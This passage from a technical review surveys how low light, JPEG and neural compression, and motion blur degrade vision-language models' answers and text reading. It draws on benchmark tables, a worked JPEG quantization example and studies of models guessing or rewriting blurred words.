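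- It treats an artefact as part of the scene. In one compressed picture it counted two jackets where there was one.
- It describes the picture as barely legible and answers anyway.

The first type cannot explain much of the loss from compression, motion blur or low light. When asked to name the damage, the model recognised each of those three in at least 98% of cases. It recognised haze in only 20% of cases and low resolution in 47%.

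The fourth type, low-visibility guessing, is the most troubling for anyone who relies on the answers. In one example, the model was asked whether a very dark picture showed a white ceiling with a rectangular light fitting and a round smoke detector. It wrote that the darkness made details hard to discern, then claimed to find faint outlines of all three and wrongly answered yes. In DarkQA, by contrast, the LLaVA-OneVision model denied that most of the objects in the dark were there. One possible reason for the difference is that the ceiling question described the objects in enough detail for the model to fill in the outlines from the description.

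Another question was whether a microwave or a pillow was longer. With clean pictures, the model chose the pillow. With low-light pictures, it described the image as extremely dark and chose the microwave as significantly larger, which is a sensible guess about microwaves in general. It could have chosen "Cannot tell" instead.

These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem because the prompt required the model to describe the degradation before answering. Unprompted, it might never have mentioned the darkness. The scoring also didn't reward the model for declining to answer, since "Cannot tell" counts as wrong when the scan contains an answer. The researchers give examples of the four types but don't count them, so it is unclear how much of the loss in the dark comes from guessing.

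### Newer models on blurred and compressed pictures

The commercial models in SpaceDG-Bench date from early 2026, and their developers have since released successors. Kim and Moon's November study of self-knowledge included GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They tested blur, JPEG compression, noise, covered areas and reduced resolution, but not low light.

Kim and Moon's resolution results show that better models don't always cope better with degraded images. On questions about text, charts, small objects and attributes, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored about 20 points higher than the open models at full size. Shrinking the images, to as little as 1/32 of their original width, removed the detail that the stronger models were better at using, and their lead disappeared.

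Newer models are not always less sensitive to compression. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) had models transcribe 170 diagrams and counted only exact transcriptions as correct. JPEG compression at quality 30 reduced the number of correct transcriptions by 14 (8.2 percentage points) for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but by only four for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Can one strength per degradation support a ranking?

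Low light and overexposure best show the difficulty of comparing degradations, because both can be measured in stops of light. SpaceDG-Bench removes about eight stops from its dark pictures but adds only about three (a factor of 7 to 10) to its overexposed ones, so it is unsurprising that darkness does more harm. In DarkQA, removing four stops without adding noise lowered the scores of six open models by only one point on average, so overexposure might well have done more harm if SpaceDG-Bench had used three stops for both.

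Blur and compression have no common unit, but other tests show how easily their ranking changes. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) measured how often Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at exploring household devices when its images were degraded to different degrees. It succeeded 55.0% of the time with undegraded images.

| Damage | Success rate | Points lost |
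|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 50 | 53.3% | 1.7 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 51.1% | 3.9 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 51.9% | 3.2 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 3 | 40.9% | 14.1 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 5 | 38.5% | 16.5 |

Whether compression or blur is more harmful depends on the severity tested. Compression at quality 20 is slightly worse than the mildest blur, but the strongest blur is four times as harmful as that level of compression.

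Whether a model appears robust can depend on how strong a degradation the test uses. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.3, a language model without built-in vision, and tested it on MMMU-Pro. Moderate noise and moderate changes of brightness caused no clear loss. Extreme noise lowered the score by 21.4 points, and a twelvefold increase in brightness lowered it by 17.5. Having the image at all had raised the score by about 21 points.

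Results from a single strength can also be misleading by chance. When *Seeing vs. Counting* compressed the same diagrams harder, at quality 10, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost only 4.1 points, half as much as at quality 30. The intervals around the two losses overlap, so harder compression probably did not help. But the model would have looked sensitive to JPEG if it had been tested only at quality 30, and its loss at quality 10 was too small to stand out from the other comparisons.

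Kim and Moon ran a pilot with three models to avoid arbitrary settings. For each degradation, they tried to choose five strengths that lowered accuracy in roughly even steps towards chance. This worked for blur, but JPEG compression caused only small losses across the open models, even at quality 1, the bottom of the scale.

That result supports one part of the SpaceDG ranking. Compression at quality 2 to 5 can hardly get any worse, so a lenient setting does not explain why it did the least harm of the three, at least for questions about rooms and furniture. The order of motion blur and low light is much less certain. Both settings are severe, but a camera can shake more than this one did, and most dim rooms are brighter than these. To lose eight stops, a living room lit at 150 lux would have to fall below 1 lux, not far above full moonlight, and a phone would respond with a longer exposure.

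A physical scale of severity would be more useful to developers. In their fog test, Fauzan and Surya measured severity as visibility in metres, at eight levels from 250 metres down to about two, and located the point at which accuracy had fallen halfway. They also converted the five fog levels of ImageNet-C to the same scale. For low light and motion blur, the equivalent would be the number of stops of light lost, or the length of the streak as a share of the picture's width, at which a model loses half the benefit of the picture. Developers could then compare those points with the light levels and shutter speeds in their own building. The more harmful degradation might differ between buildings.

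## JPEG and other compression at low bitrates

Researchers measure compression in bits per pixel (bpp), the size of the file in bits divided by the number of pixels. An uncompressed colour picture takes 24 bpp, and a JPEG that people can't tell from the original usually takes 1.5 to 2. Models lose little at such rates. Serious losses begin far lower, and they begin sooner for small print than for scenes, and sooner with JPEG than with newer codecs. (A codec is a pair of programs, one that compresses a picture and one that restores it.)

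### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG exploits the eye's weak sensitivity to fine detail, especially in colour. The encoder works in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels.
2. It usually halves the width and height of the colour channels, which removes three-quarters of their values.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values and subtracts 128 from every value.
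4. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values as 64 coefficients. One gives the block's average, and the others give the strength of wave patterns, from a gentle slope across the block to rapid alternation between pixels.
5. It divides each coefficient by the matching number in a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number.

A lossless step then compresses the numbers, and runs of zeros take almost no space. The decoder multiplies them by the values in the same table and reverses the transform, but it cannot restore a coefficient that was rounded to zero.

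The quality setting scales the quantization table. In libjpeg, a widely used JPEG program, the standard table applies unchanged at quality 50. Debian's copy of the source file *jcparam.c* gives the scaling for quality Q as 5000/Q percent below 50 and 200 − 2Q percent from 50 up. Quality 90 therefore cuts the divisors to a fifth, and quality 5 multiplies them by ten, up to a maximum of 255.

Take the thin vertical stroke of a letter, one pixel wide, with a brightness of 120 on a background of 200. Each row of the block is 200, 200, 200, 120, 200, 200, 200, 200. Because the rows are identical, only the first row of coefficients differs from zero:

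| | Average | 1 (coarsest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (finest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 496.0 | −22.1 | 104.5 | 62.9 | −80.0 | −94.1 | 43.3 | 111.0 |
| Divisor at quality 90 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Stored number | 165 | −11 | 52 | 21 | −16 | −12 | 4 | 9 |
| Divisor at quality 5 | 160 | 110 | 100 | 160 | 240 | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| Stored number | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

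At quality 90, the decoder restores every pixel to within 2 levels. At quality 5, it produces the values 204, 195, 181, 172, 172, 181, 195, 204, so the sharp line becomes a wide, faint shadow. At quality 1, every divisor is 255 and every pixel in the block becomes 192.

At quality 20, JPEG keeps six of the seven detail coefficients, which helps explain why that setting did almost no harm in VLM-RobustBench. Contrast matters as much as the quality setting. A stroke with a quarter of the contrast would lose as much detail at quality 20 as this one does at quality 5, so faint print disappears first.

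A 16-pixel patch in Qwen3-VL covers four JPEG brightness blocks and, if the colour channels are stored at half resolution, one block from each colour channel. Near quality 1, most blocks are flat, so a patch contains little more than four shades and one colour. That may be enough to recognise a plate of food, but it isn't enough to read a line of small text. If software resizes the picture after compression, the block edges fall in different places in different patches.

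### Eleven codecs at four bitrates

Newer codecs replace the cosine transform with neural networks. In a learned codec such as ELIC, one network turns the picture into a compact set of numbers and another restores it, and developers train the pair to keep files small and pixels accurate. When few bits are available, the decoder minimizes the expected error by averaging the plausible values for each uncertain pixel, so the result looks blurred. In generative codecs, the decoder is also trained to produce realistic pictures, so it replaces missing detail with sharp texture. MS-ILLM does this by training the decoder against a separate network that learns to distinguish restored pictures from real ones. RDEIC and StableCodec use diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators.

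*Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three traditional, three learned and five generative codecs at four bitrates each. The researchers gave more than a million compressed images to nine open models from the Qwen, InternVL3 and Janus-Pro families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested JPEG only at the extreme quality settings of 6, 5, 3 and 1.

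Their most detailed results are for Qwen-Chat-7B, an older model. SEEDBench has multiple-choice questions about pictures, POPE has questions about whether an object is present, and OCRBench has 1,000 questions about text. Captions are scored with CIDEr. The clean scores are estimates, calculated by adding a codec's average loss to its average score.

| Codec | Bpp, first three tests | SEEDBench | POPE | Captions | Bpp, OCRBench | OCRBench |
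|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (estimate) | – | 58 | 86 | 97 | – | 480 |
| JPEG, quality 6 | 0.27–0.28 | 50.7 | 82.3 | 83.1 | 0.62 | 311 |
| JPEG, quality 3 | 0.20–0.21 | 46.1 | 77.1 | 60.4 | 0.54 | 202 |
| JPEG, quality 1 | 0.19–0.20 | 44.2 | 75.7 | 56.4 | 0.53 | 173 |
| ELIC | 0.21–0.26 | 56.7 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 0.28 | 467 |
| ELIC | 0.09–0.10 | 55.1 | 83.6 | 88.3 | 0.16 | 416 |
| MS-ILLM | 0.09–0.10 | 56.5 | 84.0 | 95.2 | 0.21 | 366 |
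| MS-ILLM | 0.01–0.02 | 43.3 | 73.1 | 53.1 | 0.08 | 101 |
| RDEIC | 0.12 | 58.0 | 84.6 | 97.8 | 0.11 | 327 |
| RDEIC | 0.03 | 54.8 | 81.9 | 89.3 | 0.03 | 166 |

(Two of the paper's tables print identical results for ELIC and MS-ILLM at about 0.06 bpp, apparently a copying error, so the table above leaves those rows out.)

Zhang and colleagues report that models begin to perform poorly at about 0.1 bpp, but the threshold varies by codec. On SEEDBench, Qwen-Chat-7B loses about a fifth of its margin over chance with JPEG at 0.28 bpp, but shows no measurable loss with RDEIC at 0.12 bpp. With JPEG, the caption score falls most steeply between quality 5 and quality 3, from 78 to 60, while the file shrinks by only a fifth. JPEG uses about six bits even for a blank block, so below a certain point it discards detail and saves almost no space. With MS-ILLM, the caption score falls sharply between 0.05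 and 0.01 bpp, from 91 to 53.

As bitrate falls, accuracy at reading text drops much earlier. With ELIC, the OCRBench score is 467 at 0.28 bpp, 453 at 0.21, 416 at 0.16 and 336 at 0.12. The study tested GPT-4o, its one commercial model, only on OCRBench. GPT-4o's score fell by an average of 83 points with ELIC and 277 with JPEG.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model. Across the four JPEG settings, Qwen2.5-VL-7B loses an average of 24.7 points on MMBench, but InternVL3-8B loses only 11.7. Larger models don't reliably lose fewer points. On SEEDBench, the InternVL3 models with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters lose 10.3, 11.6 and 10.1 points. The ranking of models stays much the same after compression. This doesn't show that stronger models are more robust, as Zhang and colleagues suggest it does, because a model with a large lead can lose more points than its rivals and still come first.

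### Counting and lettering

*When MLLMs Meet Compression Distortion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found that compression harms counting more than it harms reading large letters or recognising a scene. The SEEDBench results support this when accuracy is measured relative to guessing. Qwen-Chat-7B scores 12.4 points lower on both counting and scenes with JPEG at quality 1 than with RDEIC at 0.12 bpp, where accuracy is nearly as good as on clean images. But its counting was poor to begin with. If guessing would give 25%, it loses 63% of its margin over guessing on counting and only 30% on scenes.

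JPEG compression can also make fine features of lettering harder to recognise. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested how well models recognise typographic properties such as font and colour in images degraded in several ways, including JPEG compression at quality 75 and 10. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of three models on clean pictures at 66.7%, lost 10.2 points under JPEG compression. Qwen3-VL-8B stayed between 46% and 53% in every condition, though its lower starting accuracy left less room for a drop. Colour recognition stayed above 90%, as expected from how JPEG works, because the colour of a large area depends on block averages, which are the last information lost as compression increases.

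Mild compression, at quality 75, apparently raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. The paper suggests that the compression smooths away distracting noise, but quality 75 changes a picture so little that chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

Zhang and colleagues found that InternVL3-8B loses an average of 320 OCRBench points with JPEG, compared with 409 and 670 with the generative codecs RDEIC and StableCodec. These averages don't show that generative codecs are worse for text at a given bitrate, because each covers that codec's own range of bitrates. In the Qwen-Chat-7B results, JPEG used roughly 5 to 20 times as many bits as RDEIC. At nearly equal rates, Qwen-Chat-7B scores 327 with RDEIC and 336 with ELIC. RDEIC does slightly better on recognising short pieces of text (151 against 138) and worse on extracting information from documents such as forms (24 against 43). MS-ILLM,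 another generative codec, does worse than ELIC at a similar rate, scoring 289 at 0.15 bpp against 416 at 0.16.

### Sharp pictures of the wrong thing

*Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) describes the limiting case in which a perfect generative decoder receives zero bits about the original and could still output a random natural-looking photograph. Realism is therefore no evidence that a decoded image is accurate. Existing codecs do worse than this ideal when used below their intended bitrate range, because objects deform or vanish and the meaning of the scene changes.

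The more dangerous errors occur earlier, while the picture still looks good. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (2024) calls an error a miscompression if a person would describe the restored detail differently from the original. For example, if a blurred digit on a meter could be a 3 or an 8, JPEG leaves a smudge, but a generative decoder may draw a crisp 8. *SDGIC* (2025) reports that early generative codecs tended to invent such plausible but inconsistent details at very low bitrates.

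Compression can remove a face's identity while leaving the scene recognizable. In MME, a test that scores each skill out of 200, lowering the generative codec RDEIC from 0.12 to 0.03 bpp leaves Qwen-Chat-7B's scene score at about 164 but cuts its celebrity score from 121 to 84. ELIC causes almost the same loss on celebrities, from 109 to 71, when its rate falls from 0.21 to 0.06 bpp. The generative codec's errors are harder to notice, though, because a blurred face looks unreliable and a sharp face with the wrong features does not. A quality check that looks for blur or blocks would probably pass the sharp face, and little in the image would prompt the model to express doubt. The scores don't show how often invented detail led models to give confident wrong answers, and counting such answers would be a better test of the danger than accuracy alone.

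### Lost information or unfamiliar artefacts?

A model can fail on a compressed picture because the codec destroyed the evidence, or because the evidence remains in a form that the model hasn't learned to use. Zhang and colleagues write the total loss as the sum of the two:

clean score − compressed score = (clean score − best compressed score) + (best compressed score − compressed score)

The information gap is the difference between the model's score on the original pictures and the highest score that any retraining could reach on the compressed ones. Only a better codec can close it. The generalisation gap is the difference between that highest score and the model's score on compressed pictures before retraining, and training can close it. To estimate both gaps, the researchers fine-tuned the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL separately on pictures compressed with JPEG, ELIC and MS-ILLM. On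 POPE, JPEG compression lowered the score from 86.2 to 49.9, and fine-tuning raised it to 79.4. By this measure, 29.5 of the 36.3 lost points came from unfamiliar artefacts and 6.8 from missing information.

They then built a single adaptor for all three codecs, a retrained image encoder that also receives a label for the codec and the strength of compression. During training, it learns to turn a compressed picture into the vectors that the original encoder produces for the clean version. The table shows how much of the loss each method recovered.

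| Test and codec | Loss | Recovered by separate fine-tuning | Average loss over four bitrates (3B model) | Recovered by the adaptor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDBench, JPEG | 13.3 | 28% | 19.1 | 68% |
| SEEDBench, ELIC | 8.5 | 49% | 3.9 | 18% |
| SEEDBench, MS-ILLM | 17.7 | 14% | 5.1 | 24% |
| POPE, JPEG | 36.3 | 81% | 17.8 | 71% |
| POPE, ELIC | 9.8 | 60% | 4.6 | 74% |
| POPE, MS-ILLM | 24.8 | 51% | 7.8 | 45% |

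The recoverable share of JPEG's damage on SEEDBench is 28% by one method and 68% by the other. Bitrate may explain some of the difference, but the share is not a fixed property of a codec. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the generalisation gap and the information gap depends on the training, and that they can give only a lower bound for the first and an upper bound for the second.

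Even those bounds need a control that the study lacks. The clean score comes from the original model, while the best compressed score comes from one with extra training. If that training also improved the model on clean photographs, the formula would wrongly count the improvement as recovery from compression. This is a particular concern for POPE, whose pictures come from COCO, as do the adaptor's roughly 110,000 training pictures. Fine-tuning another copy of the model on clean COCO pictures would measure this effect.

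The distinction between information that compression destroys and information that the model fails to use still seems right. Familiarity with COCO alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 29.5 points, so the badly compressed JPEGs probably did contain evidence that the original model failed to use. The adaptor recovers much less on text, regaining 53 of the 339 OCRBench points lost to JPEG and 1 of the 625 lost to StableCodec. We would expect this if compression had destroyed the letters, although training on everyday scenes may also have taught the adaptor little about letters.

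The adaptor helps with some codecs absent from its training. Treating pictures from HM, a traditional codec, as JPEGs raises scores by about 3 points on both POPE and SEEDBench. With DiffEIC, a diffusion codec, the POPE score rises by 2 points but the SEEDBench score falls slightly. A version that works without being told the codec or compression strength recovers nearly as much on average, but it can lower accuracy on mildly compressed pictures, so it could make an app that receives mostly good photographs less accurate.

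### Codecs built for models

Removing detail the model doesn't need before compression also saves bits. *Prompt-Guided Prefiltering for VLM Image Compression* (Azizian and Bajić, 2026) uses a small network on the phone to score how relevant each part of a picture is to the user's question. A filter blurs the less relevant parts before an ordinary codec compresses the picture. At equal accuracy, this reduced the bitrate by 26–31% with JPEG and 41–49% with three newer codecs. However, a follow-up question about a blurred area would require sending the picture again.

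Liu and colleagues instead allocate more bits to important regions and give the image encoder extra features taken directly from the compressed data, which saves up to 36%. Ying, Qin and colleagues also combine a restored picture with features from the compressed data in *Token Communication for Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), and report better accuracy than other schemes for the same amount of data. Both designs require changes to the receiving model's image encoder, so developers can't use them with someone else's commercial model.

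Another option is to run the image encoder on the device and send its output instead of the image. Heidari and Tavakoli (2026), in *Compressing AI Traffic*, did this with Qwen3-VL-8B for questions about videos, and accuracy stayed close to normal until they had removed 98% of the data. But the uncompressed output takes 128 bits per pixel, because each visual token has 4,096 16-bit numbers and covers 32×32 pixels in two video frames, and there are three extra streams of the same size. A 98% reduction therefore still leaves about 2.6 bits per pixel, which is more than a high-quality JPEG uses.

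### Where compression starts to matter

For questions about the main contents of an ordinary photograph, developers can usually ignore JPEG compression at quality 20 or above. Accuracy starts to fall somewhere between quality 20 and 6, depending on the model, and falls steeply below 5. For text and diagrams, the common default of 75 is a safer minimum until someone tests the settings between 30 and 75, because Gemini 3.8 Flash made noticeably more errors in transcribing diagrams at quality 30.

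With a learned codec such as ELIC, about 0.2 bpp is enough for scenes, but text needs about 0.3. At 0.07 bpp or less, diffusion codecs can preserve the gist of a scene but are unreliable for names, numbers and faces.

These limits come mostly from tests on small pictures. Shrinking a large photograph after compression hides much of the damage, as it does with blur and noise. An app that shrinks the photograph before compressing it doesn't get this benefit.

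## Reading text through motion blur

Motion blur, like JPEG compression, removes fine detail first, so small print suffers long before a plate of food does. Unlike compression, it has a direction. While the shutter is open, a moving camera sweeps the scene across the sensor, and each pixel records the average of the points that pass over it. If the picture shifts steadily by L pixels,

blurred value at x = (1/L) · Σ (sharp value at x − i), summed over i = 0 to L − 1

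where x is the position along the path. Details much shorter than L along the path average away. Lines parallel to the path survive, because averaging ink with more ink changes nothing.

### The same smear on a dish and on a letter

Suppose a dish fills a photograph 500 pixels wide, and the camera smears it sideways by 15 pixels. A patch of curry 100 pixels across keeps its full colour over the middle 86 pixels, and only its borders soften. This fits the results on food photographs, where a blur of about this length lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points.

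For example, a capital E 20 pixels high, drawn as on an eye chart, has three horizontal bars and two gaps, each 4 pixels thick. The ink has a brightness of 40 and the paper 220.

| Part of the E | Sharp | Smeared 15 pixels vertically | Smeared 15 pixels sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the middle bar | 40 | 136 | 40 |
| Gaps between the bars | 220 | 124 | 172 to 220 |

A vertical smear turns the bars and gaps into an almost uniform grey. The middle bar comes out slightly lighter than the gaps, because a 15-pixel smear centred on the bar covers 7 pixels of ink, while one centred on a gap covers 8. The remaining difference is 12 levels, which the noise in a dim photograph can easily hide. A sideways smear leaves the bars readable but fades the upright stem and spreads each letter over its neighbours.

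The smear covers 3% of the dish's width but 75% of the letter's height. In this letter design, a vertical smear of 8 pixels, or 0.4 times the letter's height, erases the bars completely, because each blurred pixel then averages equal amounts of ink and paper. Shrinking the photograph afterwards shortens the smear and the letters by the same factor. The streaks in SpaceDG, at 5–11% of the picture's width, would erase most ordinary lettering, but they lowered the commercial models' scores on spatial questions by only 8 points.

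Low light makes long streaks more likely. A streak's length is the speed of the movement times the exposure time, so every stop a camera recovers with a longer exposure doubles the streak. Suppose a phone records 60 pixels per degree of view and an unsteady hand turns it by 2 degrees per second. At 1/100 of a second, the streak is about 1 pixel long. In a room four stops darker, the exposure is 16 times as long and the streak grows to about 19 pixels, nearly the full height of the E. Phones avoid some of this blur by merging several short exposures.

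### Text against objects

An early test seems to contradict the idea that text suffers more than objects. In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on images damaged in 19 ways, at five severities each. They used two question sets, TextVQA-C, with questions about text in photographs, and GQA-C, with questions about objects and their locations.

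At the strongest motion blur, accuracy fell from 57.5% to about 51–52% on text and from 62.5% to about 53% on objects. The model lost about 10% of its correct answers on text and 15% on objects. Usama and colleagues conclude that text recognition deteriorates most under blur and snow, but their own figures for motion blur show a larger drop on objects.

One possible explanation is the model's age. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 pixels on a side, so even without blur it can read only large lettering, which blur affects least. The prompt may also have helped. LLaVA's published test script for TextVQA adds words to the prompt that separate software found in the original, unblurred picture. If the researchers used that script, the model could have copied some answers from the prompt, however blurred the picture was.

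A newer benchmark supports the idea that blur is especially harmful to text. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 systems on 812 questions about documents, receipts, handwriting, charts and other pictures with text. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the transcription of text in pictures.) The questions are hard to guess, as GPT-5.4 answered only about 17% of them correctly without the picture.

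Before the main test, the researchers ran a pilot with six models, 100 questions and 18 kinds of damage. They adjusted the strength of each until the damaged pictures were equally far from the originals according to LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look. This provides the common scale that SpaceDG lacked. Averaged over four levels, these were the shares of right answers lost:

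| Damage | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| Glass blur | 44.5% |
| Motion blur | 29.2% |
| Defocus | 26.9% |
| Photon noise | 9.1% |
| Darkening | 5.8% |

In the pilot, motion blur did five times as much harm as darkening, the reverse of their order in SpaceDG. Part of the reversal is due to the questions, nearly all of which depend on lettering or thin lines. The images were also darkened without added noise, and other tests have found this kind of darkening fairly harmless until it is extreme. LPIPS is also not a neutral way to compare the two, because a dimmed page looks very different from the original even though every letter is intact. The pilot is therefore good evidence that blur harms reading more than plain dimming does, but its results are a poor guide to photographs taken in dark rooms.

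The main test used smears of 5 to 7 pixels. By the rule above, a 7-pixel smear straight across the bars of a letter would erase them in letters up to about 18 pixels high, but the test smeared each picture at a random angle. Averaged over motion blur and four other kinds of damage, Gemini 3 Flash kept 98.6% of its accuracy on undamaged documents and similar pictures, and Qwen3-VL-8B kept 90.3%. In their worst conditions, the 18 systems kept an average of 83% on these pictures but only 68% on charts, tables and geometry. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of that gap to misaligned colour channels, so the gap doesn't show that charts are especially vulnerable to motion blur.

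### How small the letters can get

*Hawkeye* (Tang and Shin, 2026) tests how small letters can get in real scenes before models begin to fail. Tang and Shin recruited 244 people to take pictures of food packages, books, signs and other objects with text. For the videos, participants walked backwards from the object for about eight seconds. The opening close-up supplies the correct transcription, and later frames show the same words at smaller sizes. The benchmark has 8,398 images from 1,699 videos, of which 1,413 passed the filters. The median text height falls from 28 pixels in the first frame to 11 in the last.

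The score measures how many words the transcription shares with the correct text, regardless of their order:

F1 = 2 · (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the correct text)

In the videos, scores begin to fall when the letters are about 20 pixels high. On clean, computer-drawn eye charts, most of the same models still recognise at least 90% of characters at about 5 pixels. That is close to a natural limit, because at that height an E has one pixel for each of its three bars and two gaps. GPT-4o, an older model, reaches that accuracy only down to about 7 pixels.

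The fourfold difference reflects more than motion blur. Tang and Shin explain that text in the Blurry Scene Text Recognition Benchmark becomes unreadable mainly because it shrinks. Defocus, glare, video compression and oblique angles also make it harder to read, and the researchers didn't measure the length of the motion streaks. The tasks differ too, since a video frame can contain a whole ingredients list. Still, even a little movement can make small letters unreadable. A smear of 4 or 5 pixels across the bars would erase an 11-pixel E, whereas a 28-pixel E could withstand a smear of almost 11 pixels.

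Models also fail in different ways once the text is small. The table gives invented words as the share of words in each answer that do not appear in the correct text. This is an upper limit on invention because it includes simple misreadings.

| Model | Invented words, above 20 pixels | Invented words, 20 pixels or less | Endless repetition, above 20 pixels | Endless repetition, 20 pixels or less |
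|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.9% | 26.5% | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7% | 21.4% | 4.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5 | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 produces barely more made-up text when the text is small, partly because it returns nothing for 14.5% of those frames, as the prompt instructed models to do when they could read nothing. An empty answer is much safer than a plausible but wrong one for someone who wants to know what a medicine label says.

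Repeated output can also distort average scores. *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026) tested models on the script used for Hindi. Under blur, DeepSeek-OCR had the lowest median character error rate of any system, only 1.5%, but its average was about 74%. The model repeated itself in 2–3% of samples, in one case until the output was 72 times as long as the correct text. A developer who saw only the average would think the model could not read blurred text, when an automatic limit on repetition might remove most of the problem.

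### Blurred words that become ordinary ones

A misread word is harder to notice if it suits the scene. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), who also produced the document benchmark, studied this in *When VLMs Trust Context*. They generated 781 pictures in which a misspelt word appears where the correct one would be natural, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They asked 15 models to return only the text inside a red outline. An answer is literal if it reproduces the misspelling, and a rewriting if it gives the correct spelling.

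The models rewrote an average of 26.4% of the words in clear pictures and 37.0% under moderate blur, an increase of 10.6 points. Literal answers fell by 12.6 points, so correctly spelt mistakes accounted for over four-fifths of the lost accuracy. Every model rewrote more words under blur, though the increase for InternVL3-38B, which already rewrote 58.5% of clear words, was small enough to be due to chance.

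The researchers tested four models further, applying a stronger blur in some versions and replacing everything outside the outline with grey in others. The table gives the percentage of words rewritten.

| Model | Clear | Moderate blur | Strong blur | Clear, no scene | Moderate blur, no scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 18.4 | 54.7 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 22.7 | 43.0 | 2.6 | 11.4 |
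| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 45.3 | 60.7 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 51.5 | 59.7 | 24.3 | 25.6 |

Probability theory gives a simple account of how context takes over. An ideal reader would combine the picture with prior expectations:

odds of "leopard" over "ieopard" = (odds before looking) × (how much better the picture fits "leopard")

Suppose "leopard" is 1,000 times as likely as "ieopard" to appear on a zoo sign. If a clear picture fits "ieopard" 10,000 times better, the misspelling is ten times as likely overall. Blur makes the two words look more alike. If a blurred picture fits "ieopard" only 100 times better, "leopard" is ten times as likely overall, despite the picture. Models don't necessarily calculate this way, but the steady rise in rewriting as blur increases matches the formula's prediction.

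Models can expect a particular word even without cues from the scene. With the surroundings removed, moderate blur still raised rewriting by 8 to 10 points in Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2. For Gemini and Claude, that was most of the increase seen with the scene in place. Their knowledge of spelling is apparently enough to turn "ieopard" into "leopard". The surroundings clearly added to the effect of blur only for GPT-5.2 and Qwen.

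All of these results use Gaussian blur, which spreads each point equally in every direction, roughly as poor focus does. Motion blur would preserve the strokes that run along its path. The researchers also blurred only the word, whereas a shaking camera blurs the whole picture. This difference has a limited effect, because motion blur that erases the lettering on a sign usually leaves a dolphin beside it recognisable.

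Nobody checked whether the strongly blurred words were still legible. If they were not, the ordinary spelling was a sensible guess, and the mistake was presenting it as a transcription. The rewriting rates are also a poor guide to accuracy on everyday signs, because most of those contain no misspellings and defaulting to the ordinary spelling would often give the right word.

The danger is in text that can't be predicted from context, such as surnames, serial numbers and doses. Old documents also pose a risk. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), an analysis of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that high scores on clean modern pages may partly reflect skill at exploiting regular patterns in language. On badly degraded pages, that skill can make readings less accurate.

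### What training on blurred pictures recovers

Tang and Shin trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on 6,734 of their video frames and called the results Hawkeye. On text of 20 pixels or less, the smaller model gained 14.2 points and the larger one 9.9. The larger Hawkeye beat GPT-6 Astra and two other leading models on such text by about 4 to 6 points when each answered in a single pass. Letting commercial models zoom in and reason improves their reading substantially, but takes one to seven minutes per picture.

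Training may not account for all of Hawkeye's advantage over the original Qwen models, because Hawkeye receives every picture enlarged threefold and the original models received it without enlargement. One visual token in Qwen3-VL covers 32×32 pixels, enough for about three lines of 10-pixel text, so enlargement alone could help. Running the original models on enlarged pictures would separate the two effects.

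Training also improved Hawkeye's reading more than its ability to avoid guessing. In the smaller model, training roughly halved endless repetition on small text, from 14.3% to 7.2% of frames, but the share of invented words in the remaining answers stayed at about 27%. The training labels may contribute to this, because each distant frame is paired with the transcription of the close-up, including words that are no longer visible. A model can therefore be rewarded for guessing them.

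An experiment with measuring devices better isolates the benefit of blurred training pictures. In *CAD2DMD-SET*, Valente, Dehban and Ventura (2025) made synthetic pictures of multimeters, thermometers, blood pressure monitors and similar devices, then tested models on 1,000 real photographs. InternVL2.5-26B scored 32.92 before training on the synthetic pictures. It scored 88.89 after training on 10,000 sharp ones, and 95.16 when about a fifth of the 10,000 were motion-blurred.

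The score overstates how well the model reads. It is the average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS), which for each answer is

similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to correct the answer) / (length of the longer text)

A 54-character sentence that reports a tempo of 80 beats per minute instead of 30 still scores 98%, because only one character is wrong. Much of the rise in score from 33 to 95 came from learning the expected sentence format. When Valente and colleagues asked for single values instead, the share of correct numbers rose only from 50.8% to 61.4%.

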